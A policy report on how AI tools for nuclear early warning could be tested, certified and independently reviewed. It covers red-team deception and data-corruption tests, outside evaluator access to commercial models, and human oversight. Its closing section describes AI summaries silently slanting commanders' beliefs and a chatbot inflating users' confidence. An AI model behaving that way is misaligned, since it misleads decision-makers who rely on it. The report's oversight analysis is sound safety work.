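The most important test uses data that the developer has never seen. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the main US manual on operational testing of AI, distinguishes an ordinary test set, which developers and testers share, from an independent one, which testers keep to themselves. The independent set must share no cases with the developer's data, be realistic, include unfamiliar conditions and allow for faulty inputs. For a missile filter, testers could hold back all launches from certain sites, seasons and missile types. A network that had learned to recognise the launch site instead of the missile's motion would do noticeably worse on those launches.

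Testers should then damage the inputs, for example by cutting a satellite link, replaying an old message, setting a clock a few seconds wrong or feeding in readings from a failing detector. In June 1980 NORAD's sensors worked and the error entered further along, so these tests have to cover the whole path from the sensor to the commander's screen. A separate team should try to deceive the network, both by hiding a launch and by faking one. The manual requires tests of this kind, including attempts to corrupt the training data.

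Reviewers check calibration by grouping past alerts by confidence score and counting how many in each group were correct. Among 200 alerts with a score of 95 per cent, about ten should be wrong, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 16 errors. If 30 were wrong, the software would be overconfident. No such record exists for attacks, so reviewers should reject any display that presents a model's raw score as the probability of an attack.

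The last tests before deployment put operators and software together. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a model may not correspond directly to how well it works in operations. *Deep Learning Models are Only As Good as Their Users* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from Sandia National Laboratories, where people searched images for a perfectly formed letter T. They found it 74 per cent of the time without help and more than 90 per cent of the time when a model's marking pointed to it.

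When the model missed the T and marked nothing, people succeeded 75 per cent of the time, about as often as they had without help. When it marked something else instead, their success rate fell to about 68 per cent, seemingly because the wrong marking drew them away from the T. A trial of the software alone could not have measured that effect.

The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing AI for nuclear command with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. A trial with rested volunteers would probably make the tool look better than it is.

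### Running beside the existing system

Next, the tool should process live data for at least a year while its output goes only to the reviewers. Crews would continue to use the existing system, so nobody's decisions would depend on the new tool. Reviewers would investigate every case in which the two systems disagreed.

This trial has an advantage over recorded data because a developer cannot have trained a network on launches that have not happened yet. It also exposes the tool to late messages, maintenance work and unusual weather. The trial should cover every season. The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 probably depended on the sun's position near the autumn equinox, so a trial from October to August could have missed the problem.

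### How many clean days are enough?

Suppose the tool raises no false alarm in *n* days. If the true chance of a false alarm is *p* a day, the chance of *n* clean days in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians find the value of *p* at which such a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the daily rate. The true rate may be much lower, but the clean record cannot show that it is.

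| Record without a false alarm | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 90 days | About one a month |
| 1,000 days | About one a year |
| 10 years | About one every 3 years |
| 30 years | One every 10 years |
| 82 years | One every 27 years |

The last row uses the false-alarm rate of the imaginary detector in the earlier Bayes' rule example, 1 day in 10,000. Demonstrating even that fairly modest rate would take about 82 years without a false alarm, which is too long for any one person to complete the trial. A single false alarm during a trial raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so showing a rate of at most one a decade would take 47 years instead of 30.

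The same rule applies to missed launches, except that reviewers count launches instead of days. They need about 300 launches without a miss to show that the tool misses fewer than 1 in 100. This is more achievable because recent wars have involved hundreds of missiles in a day. But few if any of those were intercontinental, and 100 missiles fired together in the same weather provide less evidence than 100 separate tests.

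The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that conditions stay the same. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examined the independence assumption for software that protects a nuclear power plant. It found that this assumption can make an assessment "extremely optimistic", because software with an unacceptably high failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long test. Testing a warning tool on a thousand calm days, for instance, provides little evidence of how it would behave in a crisis, when missiles are flying and an adversary is jamming the sensors.

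In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that a flawless record sometimes justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. One possible reason is that the testers may have kept repeating the same easy case. They also found that operational testing is futile if the assessors start with too little confidence in the system, because even good results will eventually lower that confidence. This is a reason to finish the fault and deception tests before starting to count days without a failure.

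Simulation can supply a million days of data quickly, but the resulting bound applies only to simulated days. If the simulation leaves out sunlight reflecting off high cloud, a million days without a false alarm provide no evidence about that danger. Simulation is much better for finding failures than for ruling them out. A false alarm gives engineers something to look for in real data, while a pass shows only that the tool can handle the problems the programmers thought of.

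Recordings from real sensors are more useful for counting false alarms. Ten years of recordings would give reviewers about 3,650 real days to replay, as long as the developer had not trained the network on them and the sensors had not changed much. Even if the tool raised no false alarms on those days, a rate of one every three years would still be plausible. Installing the tool at ten stations would not produce evidence faster if they all receive the same data.

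Updates make the problem worse because a retrained network can make new mistakes. The old network's clean days are therefore weak evidence about the new one, and the count has to start again. A tool that engineers retrain every three months never builds up more than about 90 clean days. Reviewers could recover some of the lost evidence by replaying all the old recordings through each new version, but they should also insist on fewer updates.

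Reviewers should keep old false alarms on the record. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites work by Littlewood and Wright on what to do when software fails a test and engineers repair it. It is more cautious to keep both the failure and the earlier successes on the record, and assume that the repair changed nothing, than to start again from zero. With a retrained network, reviewers have reason to be stricter still and give little credit for the earlier successes.

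### In service

Since no practical trial can show that serious false alarms are rare enough, the review has to continue after deployment. The software should log its inputs, version number and output, along with what the operator saw and did. Crews should report near misses as well as accidents, including the kind of corrupted message that NORAD did not record before June 1980. A House Armed Services Committee draft of the 2027 defence bill would create a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

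Test results also go out of date. Richard and colleagues recommend giving them an expiry date and requiring permission to use a system to be renewed. They studied AI agents, which may change even without an update because they can choose their own sources and remember earlier work. A missile filter is more stable, but its surroundings change as sensors age and other countries build new missiles. Reviewers should repeat the tests on unseen data and with operators after each update, and at least once a year.

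Somebody must also have the power to withdraw the tool, and should decide in advance what would trigger a withdrawal. Otherwise, commanders who have come to depend on the tool will find reasons to keep it. The trigger might be one missed launch of a familiar missile, or a sharp rise in the share of alerts that operators accept without opening the raw data.

That power is of little use if the crew can no longer work without the software. If the Space Force's filter removes 80 per cent of false tracks and the service cuts its crews to match, switching the filter off will leave the remaining staff with about five times as much work.

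Reviewers should make crews work without the AI tool several times a year, including on a busy shift and at short notice. They should run these tests on a realistic copy of the system while the live system keeps running, and measure how many launches the crews miss and how long each report takes. The backup must also be separate from the tool. If the old display now gets its data from the new fusion software, it will fail when that software fails. If crews cannot meet the warning standard without the tool, the government should add staff or restore the old equipment before it relies on the tool any further.

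### Using launches that other states announce

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area of long-range ballistic missile launches. Anand and colleagues suggest building on such agreements to create a multilateral notification system, partly because the notices would give states another source of information with which to "scrutinise the performance of EWS" (early warning systems).

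They do not explain how this would work, but the method could be simple. Reviewers would run a copy of the software on live sensor data without giving it the launch notice. After the launch, they would check whether the software had detected the missile, how long it took, and how close its estimates of the launch and impact areas were to the announced ones. The crew on duty would still receive the notice, because hiding it from them could cause the kind of false alarm the review is meant to prevent. Reviewers could also use cancelled launches to test fusion software that reads the notices, since it might count a notice as evidence of a launch that never took place.

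Each announced launch gives reviewers a case with a known answer that the software's developer did not choose. This would be especially valuable to a state with few satellites and a small archive. But most of these tests involve a single missile from a familiar test range, so a filter that relied on the launch site would pass easily. Notices are also poor evidence about false alarms, since some launches may go unannounced. If 50 announced launches a year were visible to a state's sensors, it would take six years to collect the 300 needed to show a miss rate below 1 per cent.

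### What published frameworks require

No public framework covers all these steps. The four most relevant documents have different purposes, which explains some of their gaps.

| Source | Main checks | After an update | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues | Performance in the widest likely range of conditions | Not specified | No defined task, score or pass mark |
| Federation of American Scientists | False content, over-reliance, cyberattack | Not specified | No pass marks or trials without the tool |
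| Department of Defense | Unseen data, deception, operators with the tool | Further tests when set criteria are met | Excludes generative AI |
| DIU | Documentation of models, data and methods | Automated retraining counts in a bidder's favour | Validation on realistic cases is optional |

Anand and colleagues want states to set up a "common task framework" for deep learning in early warning. In machine learning, this usually means that developers work on the same task with the same training data, and a referee scores their systems on hidden test data. This would let a government compare rival suppliers' systems with each other and with its existing software. It could also encourage developers to improve their scores while neglecting anything the test doesn't measure, so the referee would have to keep adding new cases.

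The Pentagon and the US intelligence agencies have begun seeking something similar. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* describes a request for software that would connect to different AI models, score them on shared tests and keep monitoring them in difficult conditions, including deliberate attacks. The request is for general AI evaluation, so someone would still have to write tests for missile warning.

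The Federation's proposal is the only one of the four written specifically for AI in the US nuclear enterprise. Strategic Command, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, two Pentagon policy offices and the agency responsible for nuclear warheads would write a risk assessment framework. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's central AI office would then apply it. The Federation notes that public tests for false content are not enough, because a model must be tested on data like those it will process in use, which may be secret. The proposal is mainly concerned with generative AI, so it would help to fill the largest gap in the Pentagon's manual, which does not cover, for example, a tool that summarises intelligence reports.

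The manual is the most complete of the four. It gives testers access to the training data and the model, and requires them to watch for changes in incoming data and to support reverting to an earlier version or a safer mode. Testers must also plan for the possibility that training the same network twice will produce different models. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier tests done during development.

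The Pentagon's ability to carry out all this testing is less certain. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that staff cuts had reduced the capacity of the office that issued the manual. The office had 173 weapons programmes to oversee in 2025, and some of the remaining staff had to assess programmes outside their expertise. Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that the office also removed its public reports from its website. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy prioritises speed.

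Congress has ordered a broader framework. Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act requires a team to develop department-wide standards for assessing AI (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The framework is due by June 2027 (AI Law Wiki, *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*). The team must assess major systems by 2028 and will close by 2030 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*). A warning tool may stay in use for decades, so another body would have to take over later tests. The AI office that leads the team is now called the Super Intelligence Office, and its website names only its two most senior officials (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

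The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) asks for less testing because its document is a request to suppliers. It requires documentation, including of how the supplier generated the data. This is essential, but a supplier can thoroughly document a bad test. DIU prefers but does not require suppliers to be able to validate the model on representative cases. Suppliers will demonstrate their tools in an unclassified setting, which presumably excludes the most relevant sensor data, and a successful prototype could lead to a production contract without further competition. The government should therefore complete the tests on unseen data before it declares the prototype a success.

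### Can anyone certify a tool for an event that has never happened?

None of these tests involves a real nuclear attack, and no review can show that a tool would work during a mass attack with damaged sensors and unfamiliar decoys. The existing warning system has never faced such an attack either, so the practical choice is between two systems whose worst-case performance is untested.

Gastelum and colleagues divide performance into how well a model recognises a signature, how well the signature indicates the event, and how well people interpret the model's output. In early warning, reviewers can test whether software recognises a missile plume and whether crews understand its output, but they cannot measure how reliably a particular pattern of plumes indicates a nuclear attack. Judging whether a pattern indicates an attack should stay with people, who can take the political situation into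 account and explain their reasons.

Even without data from a nuclear war, tests can still reveal good reasons to keep a tool out of service. A review could reject a tool that misses familiar missiles, reports an attack when a sensor fails, or counts false data from one deceived sensor as two separate confirmations. It could also find that crews make worse decisions with the tool than without it, or that they can no longer do their jobs when it is switched off.

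Passing the tests would justify only a narrow certificate. Richard and colleagues concluded that existing methods cannot support broad claims about how an AI agent will behave in military command, but that narrower claims may be possible as the methods mature. A certificate for a missile filter could state that one version misses fewer than 1 in 100 launches of listed missile types, in listed regions and seasons, based on tests with 300 launches not used to develop it. The certificate would expire after a year or when the filter is next updated. It would not authorize using the filter to judge whether a country is under attack.

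## Who could carry out the review, and how independent could they be?

Anyone who examines a nuclear warning system needs a security clearance from the government that owns it, so no reviewer can be fully independent. Five questions show how close a reviewer comes:

- Who appoints the reviewers, and who can dismiss them?
- Who pays them?
- What may they see?
- Whom may they tell?
- Can they stop a deployment?

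A reviewer can have independence or access to data without having both. A university laboratory may be independent of the military but cannot see its missile data. A warning unit's own safety officer has full access but reports to a commander who may want the tool in service.

### Six kinds of reviewer

The United States has all six kinds of body that could carry out the review. The examples in the table include JASON, a group of scientists, mostly academics, with security clearances, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which checks safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites.

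| Reviewer | Appointed by | Paid by | May see | May tell | Can stop a deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military test office (the Pentagon's operational test office) | President, with Senate consent | Pentagon | Nearly all test data | Secretary of defense, Congress | No, but full production of a major weapon has to wait for its report |
| Government auditor (GAO) | President, with Senate consent, for 15 years | Congress | Most records, with limits on intelligence | Congress; the public in part | No |
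| Legislative committee (Armed Services committees) | Congress | Congress | What officials disclose or Congress compels | Congress; the public in part | Yes, if Congress withholds money or changes the law |
| Cleared scientific advisers (JASON) | The group itself | The agency that orders the study | What that agency provides | That agency; sometimes Congress and the public | No |
| Standing safety regulator (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board) | President, with Senate consent | Congress | Weapons sites, not warning systems | Energy secretary, Congress, the public | No, it makes recommendations |
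| Temporary commission (Kirkpatrick committee) | Secretary of defense | Pentagon | Secrets that its task requires | Secretary of defense; Congress in closed session | No |

Congress can stop an AI warning tool, but it has few people who could test one. It could withhold money for a tool until it receives an independent test report. The 2026 defence act sets a similar condition, withholding some money until briefings begin on an earlier commission's nuclear recommendations (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*).

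GAO has more secure funding and leadership than the test office, and it can return years later to check whether anyone made the repairs. But it usually examines other people's evidence. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* explains that Congress has told the head of GAO to judge whether the Air Force's yearly report on its new B-21 bomber is sufficient. GAO would need to hire or borrow specialists to retest a neural network.

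Scientific advisers have the technical skill, but they depend on whoever orders the study. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* describes a JASON study of ageing plutonium that Congress requested and whose full text became public only later. A 2002 law put more distance between the government and its advisers. It required a panel of private citizens with expertise in the subject to review each year how officials certify nuclear warheads. A federally funded research centre, not the Pentagon, set the procedures for choosing the chairman, according to the text of the law on CustomsMobile. The same arrangement could work for warning software.

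The U.S. Code's *Subchapter VI—Personnel Matters* offers a useful model by requiring the Energy Department's safety overseers at defence nuclear sites to be independent of the sites' managers and their advisers. No comparable regulator for warning software is publicly known.

Temporary commissions can attract senior people and look at a whole system, but they disband before anyone has carried out their advice. They also tend to be set up after embarrassing failures. The Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* recounts how the Pentagon set up a task force under James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, after blunders that led to the Air Force's two top leaders losing their jobs.

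### The Kirkpatrick review

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent review of how well nuclear systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, proposed the first fail-safe review in February 1990. He told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that he wanted President George H. W. Bush to challenge the Soviet Union to conduct its own. He took the name from a 1962 novel about an accidental nuclear attack on Moscow.

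Defense Secretary Dick Cheney chartered an advisory committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former US ambassador to the United Nations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) describes how it worked. Three working groups covered security, technology and risk reduction. Five study groups examined policy, weapon systems, command and control, electronic locks, and devices that could destroy a missile after launch. To protect its independence, the committee heard from outside experts, used "red teams" to look for weaknesses as an adversary would, and considered members' disagreements with the study groups' results.

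The committee had to consider both the danger that somebody might use a weapon without authority and the danger that the forces might not receive or carry out a genuine order. A review of AI warning similarly needs to weigh the risk of false alarms against the risk of missed attacks.

The committee backed more than 50 steps in 1992, according to *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024). The best documented is the addition of coded locks to the missiles on US submarines, which the Navy completed in 1996 or 1997. The public record does not show what happened to the proposals for destroying missiles in flight, or to most of those on command and control. The one clear success shows that such a review can lead to a costly physical change, but nobody outside government can say how many of the other steps were carried out.

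The committee's appointment was less independent than its reputation suggests, because Cheney ran the department under review. It probably helped that he wanted a result and that a powerful senator was watching. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, says Congress mandated the review, but Andreasen and the Nuclear Threat Initiative describe it as the administration's decision, made at Nunn's urging.

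### The review of 2022–24

The United States did not hold another such review for three decades. Nunn revived the idea in 2020 as co-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit he helped found. In December 2021 Congress used the defence act for 2022 to order an independent review "in a manner similar" to Kirkpatrick's. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review* notes that the Pentagon included warning and attack assessment systems in the review's scope, and that the aims included preventing nuclear use after a false warning.

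The review ended in 2024, and its findings remain secret. The fullest public account of what happened next is the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026), which summarizes talks between American and Pakistani experts and officials. It confirms that the review examined threats from AI, and explains why the Biden administration did not release a redacted version, although the government had released one of Kirkpatrick's report. Officials feared that other states would think they had to publish too, and would decide against holding their own reviews.

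That reasoning is plausible, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers looked at any particular warning tool, or whether the Pentagon has acted on their advice. Sources even disagree about whether Congress has been briefed. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that it had not yet been, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* says that it had. The second account is stronger because the organisation worked with Congress on the law, while Berghofer was only making an assumption.

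In September 2026, Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for new "AI-informed" reviews in every nuclear-armed state. AI casts doubt on three assumptions that she argued earlier safety reviews may have made: that systems behave largely as designed, that testing can validate a technology, and that human judgment stays central.

Her argument fits the evidence on false alarms and automation bias. But most public information about fail-safe reviews comes from the organisation that campaigns for them, and no independent study has measured how much risk the reviews remove. The interval between reviews is also a problem, because a commercial model may change several times a year. Participants in the US–Pakistan talks suggested adding shorter reviews of a single technology between the full ones, and said the AI part of the US review might already need updating.

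### American oversight in 2026

The Pentagon's operational test office has the most relevant skills, but in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to 46. That leaves almost four weapons programmes for each person, even if all 46 work only on programmes. A software project such as a filter for missile tracks may also stay too small for the law to require a report from the office.

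Other checks rely on officials who have a stake in the result. The U.S. Code's *Chapter 24* requires those responsible for nuclear systems to assess them every two years, which is useful for finding known problems but means they are judging their own work. The Pentagon also assesses how well nuclear command and control could withstand a cyberattack. Breaking Defense reports that Congress had to ask for a plan to carry out the recommendations of the first yearly assessment, which suggests that lawmakers did not expect the findings to be enough by themselves.

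Recent defence acts have added rules on AI without sending an outside reviewer into the warning system:

- The nuclear safeguards that the 2025 act seeks to protect from AI include the principle that a person must act to carry out a president's order.
- A Pentagon team, not an outside body, will run the 2026 act's framework for assessing AI.
- The 2026 act also creates a steering committee on advanced AI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reports that senior Pentagon leaders will sit on it. Its duties include considering how people can override AI.
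- Another section tells intelligence agencies to track how well their AI performs, as Tech Policy Press explains. This could matter for pre-launch warning.

The 2026 act also lets the Nuclear Weapons Council review the armed services' plans and budgets each year. The council consists of five senior Pentagon officials and the head of the agency that makes nuclear warheads, so it can coordinate the work but cannot provide outside review. For 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee has approved rules on military AI that stress human judgment while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

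A reviewer would also need someone to answer for the whole system. Hays finds that too many responsibilities for nuclear command and control are still divided, although Strategic Command leads the work. Its commander promised the Senate in 2025 that a human would stay in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. Reviewers could test that promise by asking who is in the loop when software discards a missile track.

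### Britain and France

Britain relies on a review group inside the Ministry of Defence, the Strategic Systems Performance Assessment and Analysis Group. The best public description comes from John Gower, a retired rear admiral who oversaw the nuclear deterrent until 2014. He called the group's work comprehensive and independent of policy, though he also wrote that it "worked for me". The group may be very good at finding faults, but it reported to the person who oversaw the system it examined.

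British officials say the United States also reviews their safeguards every year, under a 1958 defence agreement. The American reviewers have some independence because they do not answer to British ministers. But Britain's missiles and its main warning radar are American designs, so the two countries could share a blind spot. At a meeting in London in October 2024, officials opposed an independent review like the American one because they thought it might duplicate existing work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *European Leadership Network–United Kingdom Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) reports that ministers cannot tell even Parliament about the arrangements.

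In March 2023 Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, asked in Parliament whether Britain would hold a review like the American one. That December, a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems published *Proceed with Caution*, which urged the government to lead international efforts to ban AI from nuclear command, control and communications. The government answered that humans would keep political control of nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI, a position that would still allow AI in early warning. Ministers had to defend their policy in public during the inquiry, but the committee had no mandate to inspect a warning system and ceased to exist after it reported.

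France does better on whom reviewers may tell. A set of legal rules called the *contrôle gouvernemental* separates the people who would carry out a nuclear order from those who keep the weapons secure. A special gendarmerie unit that does not answer to the military chief of staff does some of the checking. Members of parliament can question the armed forces minister and the chief of staff about the system. French officials were surprised to learn that this is uncommon elsewhere, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *European Leadership Network–France Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025).

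Staff also report events too small to count as incidents, a practice that would be useful for AI warning systems. The government updated the rules in 2024 to address threats to information systems and tightened control of subcontractors in 2025. Officials saw no immediate need for an independent review. The public accounts describe the security of weapons and orders but do not show whether anyone outside the programme checks warning software.

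### China, India, Pakistan and Russia

Berghofer knows of no state other than the United States that has held a comprehensive fail-safe review. Others may have done so in secret.

Chinese and American experts met in Beijing in 2024 and October 2025. They agreed to keep promoting a review in China, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026), but China has not announced one. The term "fail-safe" is itself an obstacle because it does not translate easily into Chinese. It is not publicly known who tests the data-fusion software that Chinese military researchers have studied, or whether the testers are independent of its developers.

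The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–India Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) reports that Indian participants in a February 2025 workshop generally saw value in independent reviews. They argued that India faces less day-to-day risk because it has promised not to use nuclear weapons first and keeps warheads apart from missiles. Those policies make a hasty launch less likely, but they do not make warnings more accurate. The workshop summary does not identify anyone who checks India's warning software.

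More is known about Pakistan's arrangements. The Strategic Plans Division manages the risks to weapons, scientists under the National Command Authority manage those to military nuclear material, and only a few people see the risks across the whole system each day. That could be a serious weakness if a new tool connects several parts of the system. Pakistani participants said in 2025 that safeguards would be credible only with bilateral or multilateral measures (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2025). A secret national review can still find faults, but it does little to reassure a rival.

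There is no public account of who would review AI in Russia's warning system, or in Israel's or North Korea's. Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister, joined a 2023 call for all nuclear-armed states to hold fail-safe reviews, but the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* lists no workshop with Russia.

### Secrecy

Secrecy makes it hard to tell a thorough review from a superficial one. But it also encourages candour, because crews will not disclose a weakness if they expect punishment or publicity. Participants in the US–Pakistan talks treated a promise of protection from both as a basic principle of fail-safe reviews.

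A government can keep that promise and still publish the reviewers' names, the scope of their work, the date they finished, whether they examined AI, and how many recommendations remain open. Publishing these details need not reveal how a radar works. The legislature's defence committees should receive the full report, including any dissent, directly from the reviewers, so that the department cannot soften it first. A government that fears publishing even the number of open recommendations could at least give it to those committees.

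### Too few qualified people

The fail-safe principle of "no double-hatting" bars reviewers from holding a current operational job in the nuclear forces. The rule is sensible because outsiders notice things that operators have stopped seeing, but it shrinks the already small pool of people who know both nuclear operations and AI. Retired officers and scientists can supply the nuclear knowledge, though some would be reviewing systems they once approved.

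A government could pair a retired warning officer with a machine-learning engineer who has a clearance and have them investigate the same failure, so it would not need to find many people with both skills. Once the officer had identified a missing track that matters, the engineer could explain how the network might have lost it. A small permanent staff could keep each team's methods and test data so that the next team does not have to start again.

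### Capture by the programme

Reviewers can come to see a programme's success as their own. They may hope for a job with the supplier, depend on the military for their next contract, or spend years among people who believe in the tool. Fixed terms, rotation of some reviewers, funding from the legislature and a ban on working for the supplier soon after the review would all reduce these pressures.

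Splitting the work among several bodies would also help, because each could notice if another had become complacent. The test office could run the trials, and outside scientists with security clearances could repeat the most important ones. A temporary commission could examine the whole system every few years, and the national auditor could follow up on its recommendations.

Someone still has to be able to stop a deployment. A good rule would keep a tool out of service until the legislature's defence committees have the reviewers' report, and would let the defence minister overrule a negative finding only in writing and with reasons. The minister would then have to answer for the decision, so the finding would be much harder to ignore than if it only appeared in a classified report. This would be better than giving outside reviewers an absolute veto over nuclear warning, which would be hard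 to reconcile with democratic control of the military and could leave a country with a worse system.

### Models the state did not build

A military that buys a commercial language model depends on a company for facts about the model's training, weaknesses and updates. In late 2026, two AI companies gave outside evaluators unusually close access, and the terms of that access show what a government might ask for.

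| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each |
| Publication | No company veto; narrow redactions allowed | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

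Anthropic set out its terms for outside evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI set out its terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic gives one group deep access, while its other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish. OpenAI brings in more groups, so one is more likely to catch what another missed, but each sees only what its agreement covers. METR works with both companies, so a weakness in its methods could affect assessments of both companies' models.

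Both arrangements give the evaluators fairly good access and leave them fairly free to share what they find. But the companies chose the evaluators, and the announced terms do not include a right to block a release. The arrangements also cover the companies' models in general, while a military might use a modified version on a secret network, with intelligence reports that the evaluators have no clearance to read. A good public assessment would therefore be weak evidence of how that version summarises a warning.

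A government that wants to use such a model in early warning should therefore write its own terms into the contract. These should let it choose the evaluators, have them test the exact version crews will use, and receive their findings without the company's redactions. They should also require the company to give notice of every update and let the military keep the tested version until reviewers have approved the new one.

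## Can informed leaders and outside review make AI warning safe enough?

Even if a nuclear-armed state trained its crews and leaders well and let outsiders with security clearances test its warning software, specialists would still disagree about whether it should use AI in early warning. Some expect experience to reduce the danger. Others would keep AI out of the most important judgments, or change nuclear plans so that a false alarm does less harm.

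### The case for careful use

Horowitz (2026), a political scientist who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, gives the fullest argument that the danger can shrink with time in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He expects trust in a new technology to go through three periods. At first, people expect more than the technology can do and rely on it too much. Disappointments and accidents then create a "trust gap", in which people underrate a technology that has since improved. As they gain knowledge and experience, their expectations come to match its performance.

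The trust gap can also do harm. In the American Civil War, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already mature, and the delay in adopting them probably hurt their army. In early warning, officials who distrusted good software might ignore its evidence that an alarm was false.

Horowitz recommends training for operators, commanders and senior policymakers to bring expectations into line sooner. He also thinks militaries have their own reasons to be careful, because they want their systems to work and leaders want to keep control of escalation. Sarah Mineiro, a space policy specialist, was bolder in the *PONI Live Debate* (2025), held publicly by the Washington think tank CSIS. She would allow AI almost everywhere in NC3 except for launching nuclear weapons without human supervision, though she said she was probably exaggerating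 a little for the debate. Like others, she argued that faster data processing would give leaders more time to decide.

The Pentagon is moving slowly on nuclear AI for now. Scharre and Depp (2026) found in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis, although work continued in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity. This gives the Pentagon time to prepare, but that time could end if its priorities change.

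The main weakness in Horowitz's argument is that people can't learn how far to trust a tool without feedback. People who track missiles get feedback from real launches, but nobody gets it on judgments that a nuclear attack is under way. Users' expectations of a missile filter may therefore come to match its performance, but this may never happen with software that infers another government's intentions. Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability. He also suggests that a small trust gap could be a useful hedge in detecting missile attacks.

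Horowitz gives more weight to a state's confidence in its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Neither training nor review can provide that confidence. A state that has it has little reason to accept an unreliable tool for the sake of speed, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may find automation more tempting. If he is right, the states that most need careful training and review may be the least willing to wait for them.

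Horowitz treats this as a question that evidence will settle. His view would look much weaker if states with secure forces took the biggest risks with AI, or if experienced crews over-relied on it as much as beginners do.

### Beliefs that form before the alarm

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, strongly supported military AI while he ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center but made an exception for nuclear command and control, according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). Shanahan (2026) argued in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* that the greatest danger may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" long before any alarm, rather than from giving AI authority over weapons.

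He warned of "epistemic capture", which he thinks could be more dangerous than automation bias. In context, the term seems to mean that people depend so heavily on AI for their picture of the world that they no longer have an independent basis for doubting it. Someone with automation bias accepts a particular output that they could have checked, but under epistemic capture they may see nothing to check, because the evidence they would use has also come through AI.

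In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) explains how AI could influence nuclear planning without anyone putting it into a nuclear system. Output from image-recognition software built for conventional operations might go into an intelligence assessment, which an analyst might then summarise with a language model. The summary could enter nuclear planning with no label to show that AI had contributed.

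Suppose a month of slanted summaries raises a president's estimate of the daily chance of an attack a thousandfold. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, an alarm from the same detector would then look 91 per cent likely to be real instead of 1 per cent. The detector would have worked as designed, so a review of its software would find nothing wrong.

There is some evidence that AI can have this kind of effect. Defense One (2026) reported on a Princeton study in which a popular chatbot's default behaviour made users more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current AI can amplify leaders' psychological blind spots and overwhelm them with information in a crisis. But a chatbot's effect on its users is only indirect evidence about an intelligence staff, whose members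 can challenge each other. Analysts can also mislead themselves without software, as they did before Pearl Harbor.

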